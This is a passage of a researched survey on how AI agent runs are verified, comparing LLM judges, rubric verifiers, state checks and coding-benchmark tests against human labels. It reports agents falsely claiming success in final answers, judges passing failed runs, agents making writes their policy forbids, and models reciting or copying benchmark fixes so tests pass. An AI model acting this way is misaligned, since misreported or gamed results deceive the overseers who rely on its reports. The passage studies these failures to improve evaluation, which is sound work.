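The Universal Verifier's designers were reacting to two older LLM judges. One comes with WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites, and reads the agent's screenshots and final answer in a single call, without the list of actions. In its developers' test, it agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a κ of 0.70. It did worse in later tests. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 websites, with at least two people labeling every run. The WebVoyager judge agreed with the people on 73.9% of runs using GPT-4o and 78.7% using o4-mini. The disagreement arose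 mainly because agents made false claims in their final answers, which led the judge to pass failed runs. Long runs also produced more screenshots than the judge could handle well.

Xue and colleagues built a replacement, WebJudge, that works in three steps. A model first lists the key points that the task requires. It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, keeping those above a threshold. Finally, it uses the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions to reach a verdict. With o4-mini, WebJudge matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average.

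WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because of those false claims. This protects it from misleading answers but leaves it little way to tell whether the agent delivered what it found. In one of Rosset and colleagues' runs, an agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps on the transit authority's website but never gave the list to the user. That run would look complete from the screenshots alone.

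*StructAgent* (2026) used a WebJudge-style grader with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. The grader agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 runs (86%), almost the same as the 2025 figure, though on different runs. It wrongly passed 7 runs and wrongly failed 14. Because these errors partly cancel, the success rate calculated from its verdicts was only 4.7 points below the human one. A small gap in success rates is therefore poor evidence that a judge is right about individual runs.

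In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues made the first broad comparison of LLM judges with experts on web-agent tasks. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled 1,302 runs by four agents. A second expert relabelled one agent's runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of those runs. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and none reached 70% precision, the share of runs passed by a judge that had actually succeeded. Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and WebJudge with o4-mini soon reached 82% precision on the same runs.

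Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's own account. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed the run. The judge also passed the cereal run and described a purchase that never took place.

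The expert labels in AgentRewardBench are open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues had one of their own experts re-judge 30 runs that the benchmark's experts had labelled successful. In all 30, the agent had stopped on its own. The new expert called 8 of them failures. In one of those 8, the task was to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one that showed a mobile screenshot.

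The 8 of 30 is a share of the runs labelled as successes, so it is not a false-pass rate in the sense used here. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 44%. Nobody rechecked the runs that the original experts had failed, so the relabelling could reveal labels that were too generous but not ones that were too harsh. Still, it shows that two experts trained in the same team can agree on nine runs in ten while an expert from another team rejects about a quarter of the runs they labelled as successes.

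### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

The Universal Verifier divides the judgement into many narrow questions. On the traveller's request to cancel a hotel booking if cancelling is free, it would work as follows:

1. A model writes the rubric from the request alone, and another call checks whether any criterion depends on another.
2. A model scores the rubric using only the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
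3. A separate call for each screenshot rates how relevant it is to every criterion. The verifier keeps the most relevant few for each criterion and prefers later screenshots when there is a tie.
4. A model examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it shows about the criterion, such as a fee of 80 euros in the terms.
5. The verifier removes criteria whose conditions turned out not to apply, and compares the rubric's assumptions with what the screenshots show.
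6. A model scores the whole rubric again with this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot counts.
7. A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate, such as an upgrade to another booking.
8. A final call decides the outcome.

The verifier then classifies any errors and identifies the step where each occurred. Scoring twice, with and without screenshots, helps expose false claims. When a model sees the agent's claims and the screenshots together, it may use the screenshots to supply support that the agent never had. A difference between the two scores flags a claim for closer inspection.

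The Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each criterion, which also helps on long runs. WebJudge keeps the screenshots most relevant to the task as a whole, so several views of the booking page could displace the one that shows the fee.

Writing the rubric turned out to be unusually important. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of their improvement in κ. One of their tasks asks the agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite for the coming Saturday, then find songs on Spotify by any of the artists performing there. An early version of the verifier scored one run like this:

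| Criterion | Old rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event name, date and place | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| List of performing artists | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Search for an artist on Spotify | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Choice of songs | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Ticket information | 0 of 1 | Absent |
| Link to the event | 0 of 1 | Absent |
| Links to the songs or artist | 0 of 1 | Absent |
| Total | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

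The last three criteria in the old rubric are phantom criteria, requirements that the user never stated. The verifier counts a process score of at least 80% as a success, and these criteria lowered the score below that threshold, so the same work failed instead of passing. The improved rubric is still coarse, since one more lost point would have lowered the score to 67% and failed the run.

The Eventbrite task can also illustrate cascading errors, where one mistake loses the agent points on several criteria. Suppose the agent had misread the date and chosen Sunday's concert. The artists, the Spotify search and the songs would then all belong to the wrong event, and a rubric that penalized every resulting error would give 0 of 6. The Universal Verifier scores each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that step, so it would deduct up to 3 points for the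 event and leave the other 3 intact.

A real run in the paper was scored the same way. The agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for that mistake but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. This leniency applies to the process score, but the run still fails on outcome because the user gets the wrong answer.

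These steps take many model calls. Suppose the hotel run has 20 screenshots and four criteria, and the verifier selects 12 different screenshots. The verifier uses three calls to write the rubric, check it and score the text record. It then uses 20 to rate the screenshots, 12 to extract evidence and one to resolve the condition about the fee. The last four are for checking assumptions, rescoring, looking for side effects and deciding the outcome. The total is 40 calls, not counting the error report.

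How long a user waits depends more on the number of sequential stages than on the number of calls. The verifier's 40 calls form only 10 stages because the calls that rate screenshots can run in parallel, as can those that extract evidence. A run with 40 screenshots would need 20 more calls but no more stages, provided the verifier still selected 12. Running the last three steps three times and taking a vote would add 6 calls and no stages. On the original run, WebJudge would need 22 calls in three stages, and WebVoyager's judge would need one call.

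### Results on CUAVerifierBench

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, with human labels for both process and outcome. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, the internal set. Raters hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106 on the tasks that Xue and colleagues had assembled, with at least two raters per run. The results for outcome were:

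| Verifier and model | Internal: κ | Internal: false-pass | Internal: false-fail | Browserbase: κ | Browserbase: false-pass | Browserbase: false-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
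| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier had the highest κ and the lowest false-pass rate on both sets. On the internal set, it almost never passed a failed run, but it marked about a third of the successful runs as failures. For process, its κ was 0.59 on the internal set and 0.43 on the Browserbase set.

Giving the two older judges a newer model made them stricter, but not consistently better. On the internal set, WebVoyager's false-pass rate fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false-fail rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge's κ on that set fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its pipeline design, not the model.

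Another of their experiments shows that the low false-pass rate needs a strict model as well as the pipeline. They ran the whole Universal Verifier on the internal set with different models. With GPT-4o, κ was 0.53, well above the 0.31 that WebVoyager's judge reached with the same model, so the design clearly helps. But the false-pass rate was 0.36 with GPT-4o and zero with GPT-5.2. Strictness also has a drawback, since GPT-5.2 failed 28% of successful runs and GPT-4o only 12%.

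In that experiment, GPT-5 and o3 reached a κ of 0.72, GPT-5.4 reached 0.70 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.68. These differences are too small to rank the models, because κ varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when the researchers reran the verifier with identical prompts. This variation arose mainly because the model wrote a different rubric each time.

### Does it agree with people as well as they agree with each other?

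Rosset and colleagues say that an automatic verifier can match human raters, agreeing with them about as well as they agree with each other. On the Browserbase runs, the κ for outcome was 0.53 to 0.57 between two raters and 0.58 between the verifier and the raters' combined label. For process, the raters' κ was 0.36 to 0.45 and the verifier's was 0.43. The claim holds reasonably well for process, where people agree less, but for outcome it depends on when the raters gave their labels.

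Raters judged each run twice. In the first stage, they saw the task, the record and the verifier's rubric without its scores. In the second stage, they saw the verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their judgments. The headline κ of 0.58 uses second-stage labels. Against first-stage labels, the verifier's κ was only 0.39, while the raters' κ with each other was 0.57.

Rosset and colleagues publish rates for both stages, not counts, but the following counts reproduce the rates for outcome:

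| | Before raters saw the verifier's reasons | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 11 | 11 |
| Only the raters pass | 18 | 6 |
| Only the verifier passes | 4 | 4 |
| Both fail | 73 | 85 |
| Verifier's false-fail rate | 18 of 29 (62%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| κ between verifier and raters | 0.39 | 0.63 |

On these counts, the whole improvement comes from the raters changing successes to failures. They first judged 29 runs successful, but only 17 after reading the verifier's reasons. Individual raters changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

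Many of the changes were probably corrections. One rater had passed a run in which the agent searched for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the filtered list. The same rater had accepted an agent's list of services at a parcel shop because they sounded plausible, then found that no screenshot showed them. But raters who have read a verifier's arguments are no longer independent of it, so their agreement with it cannot show that it matches human judgement. The researchers could have separated correction from persuasion by showing some raters a wrong verdict with plausible reasons and counting how many accepted it.

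Even the first stage was not fully independent, because the raters read criteria that the verifier had written. Sharing criteria and combining the labels of two or more raters should both have increased agreement, but κ was still low, at 0.39.

The published κ values are not all consistent. The second-stage κ is 0.58 in the main comparison, which averages three runs of the verifier, and 0.63 in the comparison of the two stages. The text also describes agreement between the raters as improving slightly in the second stage, although their κ fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Agreement can improve while κ falls, since raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5% but the verdicts became more lopsided.

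The internal set cannot settle the matter because Rosset and colleagues used it to develop the verifier. The first author revised the system over 32 experiments in three weeks, checking κ on the same 140 runs each time, until κ rose from near zero to about 0.7. The raters for that set also followed the edge-case rules built into the verifier, so some of the agreement comes from shared rules. The result is useful to a team that accepts those rules, but it is little evidence that the verifier would match users who judge the cases differently.

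The sizes of the two sets limit what they can show about successes the verifier missed. The published rates imply about 81 successes in the internal set, of which the verifier marked about 26 as failures. For the Browserbase set, they imply only 17 successes by the second-stage labels, so a single run changes the false-fail rate by 6 percentage points. Both sets also come from one small agent. A stronger agent makes different mistakes, and the verifier may judge its successes more or less accurately.

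### What a strict verifier does to a published score

Rosset and colleagues also regraded runs from the WebVoyager tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of them according to the original judge and on 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. Errors by both judges could contribute to these gaps. Xue and colleagues had already found the original judge too willing to accept final answers, and the Universal Verifier sometimes rejects runs that succeeded.

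For Fara-7B, the previous section's correction, with the error rates from the internal set, gives a rough estimate of the true success rate: (0.379 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.32), or about 55%. That is well below the original judge's figure and well above the Universal Verifier's. The estimate assumes that the error rates are the same on a different set of tasks.

The verifier's error rates on the internal set cannot apply to the GPT-5 runs. The same calculation gives an impossible success rate of about 104%, so the verifier must fail a smaller share of successes on these runs than on the internal set. The true success rate would be 71% if the verifier made no errors, but 89%, close to the original judge's 90.6%, if it wrongly failed 20% of GPT-5's successes and never passed a failure. Human labels on a sample of these runs would narrow the range.

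The verifier's strictness suits some purposes better than others. A developer selecting runs to train a new model can accept losing a third of the good ones if almost none of the bad ones get through. A developer reporting a success rate gets a figure that is too low. If the verifier rejects a task that was completed, the customer may have to wait for someone to check it again.

### An audit in which people almost always agreed

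Raters can agree far more closely when the question is narrower. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores lessons from an agent's past runs. If a run succeeded by luck, the stored lesson may be wrong, so an LLM judge separates genuine successes from lucky ones. On one WebArena task, for example, the correct answer was "N/A". The agent looked at a list of projects, noted that it still had something to check, and stopped without answering. The official grader accepted the empty reply as a match.

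Two people checked 200 runs that the official grader had accepted. They agreed on 195, for a κ of 0.95. The LLM judge's κ against them was 0.89. Both κ values are far higher than any on CUAVerifierBench, but the raters had an easier task. They only had to decide whether the agent's work supported the accepted answer. The official grader had already settled whether the agent met the request, and the raters did not have to weigh a substituted website against the user's main purpose. Of the 412 runs that the judge had marked as lucky in the full collection, 345 contained no final answer, which is easy to see.

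The selection of runs also raised κ. The judge had called half of the audited runs lucky, but it gave that label to only about 5% of accepted runs overall. An even split keeps chance agreement near 50%. If the judge's error rates on each website held across the full collection, the judge would have a κ of roughly 0.75 and catch about two thirds of the lucky successes. These estimates are rough because they depend on only three lucky runs that the judge missed. The 0.89 figure also excludes five runs on which the two people disagreed and one they could not decide, which are probably among the hardest. Song and colleagues do not report whether the raters could see the judge's labels.

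Agreement varied by website even on this narrow question. The judge matched the people on every audited run from the shopping and forum sites. On map tasks, its κ with them was 0.69, compared with 0.95 between the two people.

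## Do different kinds of verifier give the same verdict?

A company that tests an agent with a state check before release often has to rely on an LLM judge once the agent is live. The switch would be harmless if both verifiers measured the same thing. Im tested this by applying four automatic verifiers to the same 2,160 customer-service runs.

The runs come from tau2-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and reads and changes a company's database under a written policy. Im used 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four gate settings. In many airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the agent should refuse.

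The verifiers had different information:

- The state check is the benchmark's own scoring, which covers the agent's required actions as well as the final database.
- The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the customer's scenario, the conversation and the log of tool calls. It judges every run twice, and a split verdict counts as a pass.
- The judge with the policy gets the same material plus the full policy document.
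- The write rule, described earlier, compares only whether the task called for a write (from the benchmark) with whether one happened (from the tool log).

### A consistent judge that rarely fails a run

The LLM judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of the runs but matched the state check on only 56.2%. Im's figures imply these counts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| State check passes | 1,136 | 17 |
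| State check fails | 929 | 78 |

The state check passed 53.4% of the runs, so a judge that passed every run would have matched it that often. The κ between the actual judge and the state check is about 0.07, close to chance. The judge passed 92.3% of the runs that the state check failed, and these runs account for almost all the disagreement.

The 98.2% self-agreement figure also overstates the judge's consistency, because a judge that passes about 95% of runs would agree with itself on roughly 90% by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement is a κ of about 0.8, which is still high enough to rule out random variation as the main reason for the gap.

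Agreement between the judge and the state check ranged from 48.8% on airline runs by GPT-4.1 mini to 68.3% on retail runs by GPT-4.1. The write rule matched the state check on 76.1% of runs and the judge on 78.2%. In 23.0% of runs, only the state check returned a fail, which can happen when an agent makes a required write but gets the details wrong. In another 20.1%, only the judge returned a pass, as in the forbidden cancellation that opens Im's paper.

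### What two people made of the same runs

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs. They saw the policy, the conversation and the writes, but not the automatic verdicts, the expected results or the name of the agent model. They answered three questions about each run because a run can be right in one respect and wrong in another. For example, an agent that confirms a request correctly but applies it to the wrong item has followed the policy but mishandled the task.

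| Question | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the task correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Did it comply with the policy? First round | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Did it comply with the policy? After a meeting on the criteria | 74.2% | 0.31 |
| Was it right to make, or not make, a write? | 75.0% | 0.48 |

At the meeting, the raters agreed to judge policy compliance by the final state and to ignore mistakes the agent had corrected during the conversation. Their raw agreement rose by nine points, but κ hardly moved because both raters called more runs compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

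The question about writes was hard to answer when a customer confirmed a change and then ended the conversation before the agent made it. The raters eventually decided that the agent should still have made the change, and this rule affected seven runs. They still disagreed on 80 of the 360 labels, and settled all of these disagreements by discussing the evidence.

The study needed outside raters but did not have them. Im designed the study and the verifiers and labelled the runs, and the second rater worked for the same company. The blinding helps, and Im released the original labels so others can check them. The main results also held when Im dropped every label the raters had settled by discussion.

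### How often the judge passes failed runs

On the task question, Im reports that the LLM judge falsely passed 39.9% of all runs and falsely failed 1.8%. These two shares add up to the judge's total disagreement with the people.

We can calculate the rate among failed runs from another published figure. A rule that answered "yes" for every run would match the people's task labels 56.8% of the time, so people labeled the other 43.2% as failures. These percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The false-pass rate as defined earlier is therefore 0.399 / 0.432, or about 92%. The judge's false-fail rate is about 3%, which gives it a Youden's J of only 0.04. Correcting a success rate measured with this judge would multiply any error in the measurement by more than 20.

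This judge was a small model that read shortened records. Im cut each tool result to 600 characters and removed the middle of long transcripts, which affected 57 of the 120 labelled runs. Im then repeated the test on complete records and added two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The error rates below use the same conversion for the task question.

| Verifier | Matches people on the task | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Wrong write decisions caught, of 53 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
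|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 89% | 2% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 89% | 0% | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 77% | 9% | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 79% | 8% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 30% | 23% | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0% | 74% | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write rule | 76.6% | 50% | 3% | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| State check | 81.8% | 16% | 20% | 0 | 40 | 9 |

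The small judge passed all 11 forbidden writes when it saw the shortened record and 10 when it saw the complete one, so missing text does not explain its leniency. Having the policy did not help it either.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better without the policy, although it still passed 6 of the 11. With the policy it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the people had judged correct on all three questions. Im does not test why. The model may have counted small breaches of procedure that the raters had agreed to forgive. Rabinovich and colleagues, whom Im cites, found that 8% to 17% of writes on the airline tasks broke the policy even when the final database was right. A judge that reads the policy strictly would fail those runs too.

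None of the four verifiers that Im ran on the full set judged policy compliance better than a rule that marks every run as compliant, which matched the human raters 68.8% of the time. The raters agreed little with each other on this question, so the result may be due to unreliable labels as much as to the verifiers.

The write rule caught all 11 forbidden writes by definition. Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the people called the write decision wrong and the benchmark expected no write, and the write rule fails every run that writes when the benchmark expects no write. The state check had a similar advantage, since a forbidden write normally leaves the database different from the expected one.

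The 53 runs with a wrong write decision are a fairer test. The write rule caught 24 of them, made up of the 11 with a forbidden write and 13 in which a required write never happened. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a write that the task called for but got the content or timing wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, but it also marked more correct runs as failures. Overall, it matched the people about as often as the write rule did. On the task question, the rule matched them 2.9 points more often, but the 95% interval runs from 14.0 points in the rule's favour to 8.2 against it, so the study does not show which is better.

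The evidence that the small judge fails is stronger than the evidence for any ranking. Advani also found that LLM judges were poor at identifying failures in 9,876 runs from the same benchmark. But 11 forbidden writes are too few to estimate a rate precisely, the agents were models from April 2025, and all the judges came from one company.

The write rule also needs information that a live service may not have. Im suggests specifying for each type of request whether a write should happen. That works for "change my address", but the hotel traveller's request to cancel "if cancelling is free" calls for a write only if the terms allow free cancellation. Checking that requires reading the terms correctly, which is a large part of the agent's own task.

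### Gates that rejected valid requests

Im also tested whether gates could stop forbidden writes before they happened. The gates used GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy, to check each proposed write. Im compared four settings:

1. No gate.
2. A check that records its verdict but lets the write proceed.
3. A check that returns objections to the agent for up to two corrections, then lets the last version proceed.
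4. The same check and corrections, but if the write still fails, the gate blocks it and ends the run.

Without gates, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%). Almost all were on airline tasks, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% on retail tasks. Im then tested eight differences between runs without gates and runs under the strictest setting, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

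The trend most favourable to gates was on airline tasks with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. In 11 pairs of matching runs, a forbidden write happened only without gates, and in 4 pairs it happened only with them. The strongest trend was against gates, on retail tasks with GPT-4.1. Judged by the write rule, 17 pairs had the right outcome only without gates, and 4 had it only with them.

A fault in the gates may explain part of the retail result. The checking model received a digest of the conversation instead of the full record. The digest contained the 20 most recent messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If it was still longer than 6,000 characters, it included only the last 8 messages. In retail, 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in airline.

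In one run, the agent proposed a valid change to an order. The order's status allowed the change, but the digest left the status out because it began at character 950 of the tool result. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because the conversation did not confirm the status, and then blocked it. In another run, the shortened digest dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The gate rejected a valid cancellation and return three times, until the agent gave up. The state check failed both runs, but the LLM judge passed them.

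Im traced the fault in these two runs but did not measure how many other runs it affected. To keep to the original plan, Im did not repair the gate, so the study gives little evidence about well-built gates. It does show that a model can be lenient when it reads a finished conversation but reject valid actions when part of the evidence is missing. Im also found a similar truncation fault in the material prepared for the human raters and corrected it before labelling began.

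### Why model judges lean towards passing

Andrade, Cha and colleagues, in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call the tendency to approve flawed runs "agreement bias". They had models that can read images judge about 1,300 runs by web and desktop agents, giving each model the task, the screenshots and the actions. The reference verdicts came from the benchmarks' scripts, some of which the researchers had corrected for clear errors.

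Agreement bias cannot arise only because the judge believes the agent's account of its work, though the earlier web-agent studies showed that this is a real problem. When Andrade and colleagues left out text written directly by the agents, the judges still approved many failed runs. The bias also appeared when the agent and the judge came from different companies, so a model's preference for its own output does not explain it either.

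The models could often describe a good run in advance. When asked how to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, a model could list filtering and sorting by price. But when shown a run in which an agent searched for the product and bought the first result, it gave reasons to accept the purchase. Andrade and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when judging a run. They suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to treat answers that please a rater as correct, but they do not test this.

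Several common remedies did little to reduce false passes. On the web tasks, asking the model to reason step by step lowered the false-pass rate only from 56% to 53%. Rubrics written for the benchmark brought it to 47%, and a longer reasoning mode to 45%. The rate was 64% when the model could choose only "success" or "failure", compared with 53% when it could also choose "partial success". When the researchers sampled many verdicts on failed web runs, only 48% were correct, so taking a vote would not help much.

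In their remedy, the model first writes down what the agent should do, using only the task and the first screenshot. It then reaches its verdict from the task, the run and these expectations. For the hotel request, it would first write that the agent should read the terms before cancelling and cancel only if there is no fee. It would then look for those steps in the run.

| Model | False-pass rate, one step | False-pass rate, two steps | False-fail rate, one step | False-fail rate, two steps |
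|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 46% | 8% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 30% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

The two-step method lowered the false-pass rate for every model tested, including several not shown here, but raised the false-fail rate for most of them. Some of the additional fails are debatable. If an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's script passes the run, but the two-step verifier may fail it because the agent never checked other prices. A user who wanted only the product would agree with the pass, but one planning to use the agent again might prefer the stricter verdict.

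Andrade and colleagues also used the verifier to give agents feedback while they worked. On the web tasks, the agent succeeded in 45% of runs without a verifier, 46% with the ordinary one and 54% with the two-step one, so better judgement improved the agent's work. The ordinary version used 1.5 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as the agent alone, and the two-step version used 2.2 times as many.

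Stronger judge models showed less agreement bias, but the bias was worse on runs by stronger agents, perhaps because their failures look more like successes. A better judge may therefore help less than expected if the agents improve too. Not all judges have this bias. GPT-5.6 Sol failed most correct customer-service runs when it was given the policy, and the Universal Verifier was also much more likely to fail a good run than to pass a bad one. Whenever a team changes the judge's model or prompt, it has to measure again whether the judge tends to pass bad runs or fail good ones.

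### The same verdict for different reasons

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether a judge that repeats its verdict also repeats its reasons. The study, from the personnel software company Workday, covers applications that write text, not agents that change data. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same models then judged whether each text followed its instructions, with 90 repetitions of every check.

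When a check was repeated, the judges gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. To compare their reasons, Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or main assertion from each explanation and grouped the ones that matched. Reasoning stability is the share of repetitions in the largest group. It was 99% for checking whether a review contained a required phrase, but only 19% for checking whether the review had at most 200 words. A judge might count 185 words one time and 192 the next, and pass the text both times.

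Those verdicts could still be right, since 185 and 192 are both under the limit. A judge's unreliable counts become a problem when the text has 198 or 203 words, because a small error can then change the verdict. The explanation is also poor evidence for an auditor, who cannot tell which count to believe.

Checks on style had reasoning stability between 35% and 83%, but these figures are harder to interpret because a judge may cite "lead" as an action-oriented word in one repetition and "transform" in another, and both may be good examples. The strict grouping may also have separated some explanations that differed only in wording. The judges were older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and newer ones may count better.

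Shergadwala recommends using code for anything it can check exactly, such as word counts and required phrases, and models for tone and meaning. The study left out conditional instructions, which have the form "if X, do Y". When Y is missing, a judge that sees only the output cannot tell whether X was false or the application ignored the instruction. The hotel request is also conditional. Code could check it if the fee were a number in a database, but if the terms are written in prose, something has to interpret them first.

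### Fixed tests can be consistently wrong

Code gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong if the test is poorly written. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, asks an agent to fix a real problem in an open-source project and then runs tests on the changed code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks that people had reviewed, partly because the original set contained unfair tasks.

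In February 2026, OpenAI advised against using that subset too, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its auditors had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the subset). Some tests rejected working code, which can happen, for instance, when a test requires a function name that appears in the original fix but not in the problem description.

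OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones. The 16% is therefore not an estimate of all faulty tasks. It also cannot serve as a false-fail rate, because it is a share of tasks, not runs.

The audit also found that the tasks had leaked into training data. The technology news site The Decoder named three models that could write out some of the original fixes from memory: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. When a test passes a remembered fix, its verdict on the code is correct, since the fix does solve the problem, but the pass is not evidence that the agent could solve a new one.

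OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, an agent that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

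Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a task can be misleading without being impossible, but others may not be. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories. The tests checked only the final code, so they could not distinguish a copied fix from an original one.

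A faulty test is easier to inspect than a lenient judge. A person can read the test, find the unfair requirement and fix it for all future runs. But someone has to notice the fault first, and human review before release missed the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

### When the labels do not match

Two verifiers can also disagree because they sort runs into different categories. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* In one test, an agent acts as a judge and writes a ruling on a real US Supreme Court case. The researchers insert a false statement about the case's procedural history into one side's argument, leave the court record correct, and check whether the ruling repeats the error.

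The researchers scored 3,832 rulings, first with text patterns written for each case and then with a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had to support its label with an exact quotation. If the quotation did not match the ruling, the pattern's label stood. The model's review left the label unchanged for only 172 rulings, or 4.5%.

The model could label a ruling as "adopted" (it repeats the error), "corrected" (it names the error and rejects it), "truth stated" (it gives the right fact without mentioning the error) or "silent". The patterns had no "truth stated" category, so they marked such rulings as silent. This mismatch accounts for 2,936 rulings, or 80% of the disagreements. Merging "truth stated" and "silent" raises agreement from 4.5% to 81%.

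The merged figure still hides a serious disagreement about which rulings repeated the error:

| | Final label: adopted | Final label: not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern label: adopted | 27 | 369 |
| Pattern label: not adopted | 84 | 3,352 |

Raw agreement on this narrower question is 88%, but κ is only 0.06. In 341 rulings, the patterns matched the false statement and returned "adopted", while the model returned "corrected" because the ruling quoted the statement to reject it. The patterns alone would have given a count of 396 adoptions, compared with 111 after the model's review.

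Human raters agreed with the model's labels more than with the patterns', but not completely. Three raters labelled a sample of 100 rulings, chosen to include many of the rarer labels. A majority confirmed only 5 of the 15 adoptions the model had found. The raters also disagreed with each other, and one labelled 76 of the 100 rulings as corrected. Xie and colleagues recalculated the overall adoption rate from each rater's labels and got values from about 0% to 13%.

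They have since tried replacing the four labels with factual questions, such as whether the ruling follows the court record and whether it names the lawyer's statement as wrong. A fixed procedure then turns the answers into a label. In a small pilot, two new raters' answers led to the same label on 6 of 10 rulings.

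## Does a verifier judge better when it can inspect the result itself?

The LLM judge in the hotel example could read only the conversation, so it passed a cancellation that never happened. A model-based verifier can also work from the full trajectory as text (a transcript), a copy of the data from when the agent stopped (a frozen snapshot), or tools that let it query the system itself (live access). Ideally, a snapshot comes with another copy from before the agent started. Each kind of evidence is enough to check some claims about the booking but not others.

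| Claim | Transcript | Frozen snapshot | Live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read the terms before cancelling | Yes, from the log of tool calls | No, since reading changes no data | No, unless the system logs page views |
| The booking is cancelled | Only if a tool result shows it and is correct | Yes, at the time of the copy | Yes, at the time of the check |
| The hotel charged no fee | Only if the agent looked | Only if the copy includes payments | Yes, if the verifier can open the account |
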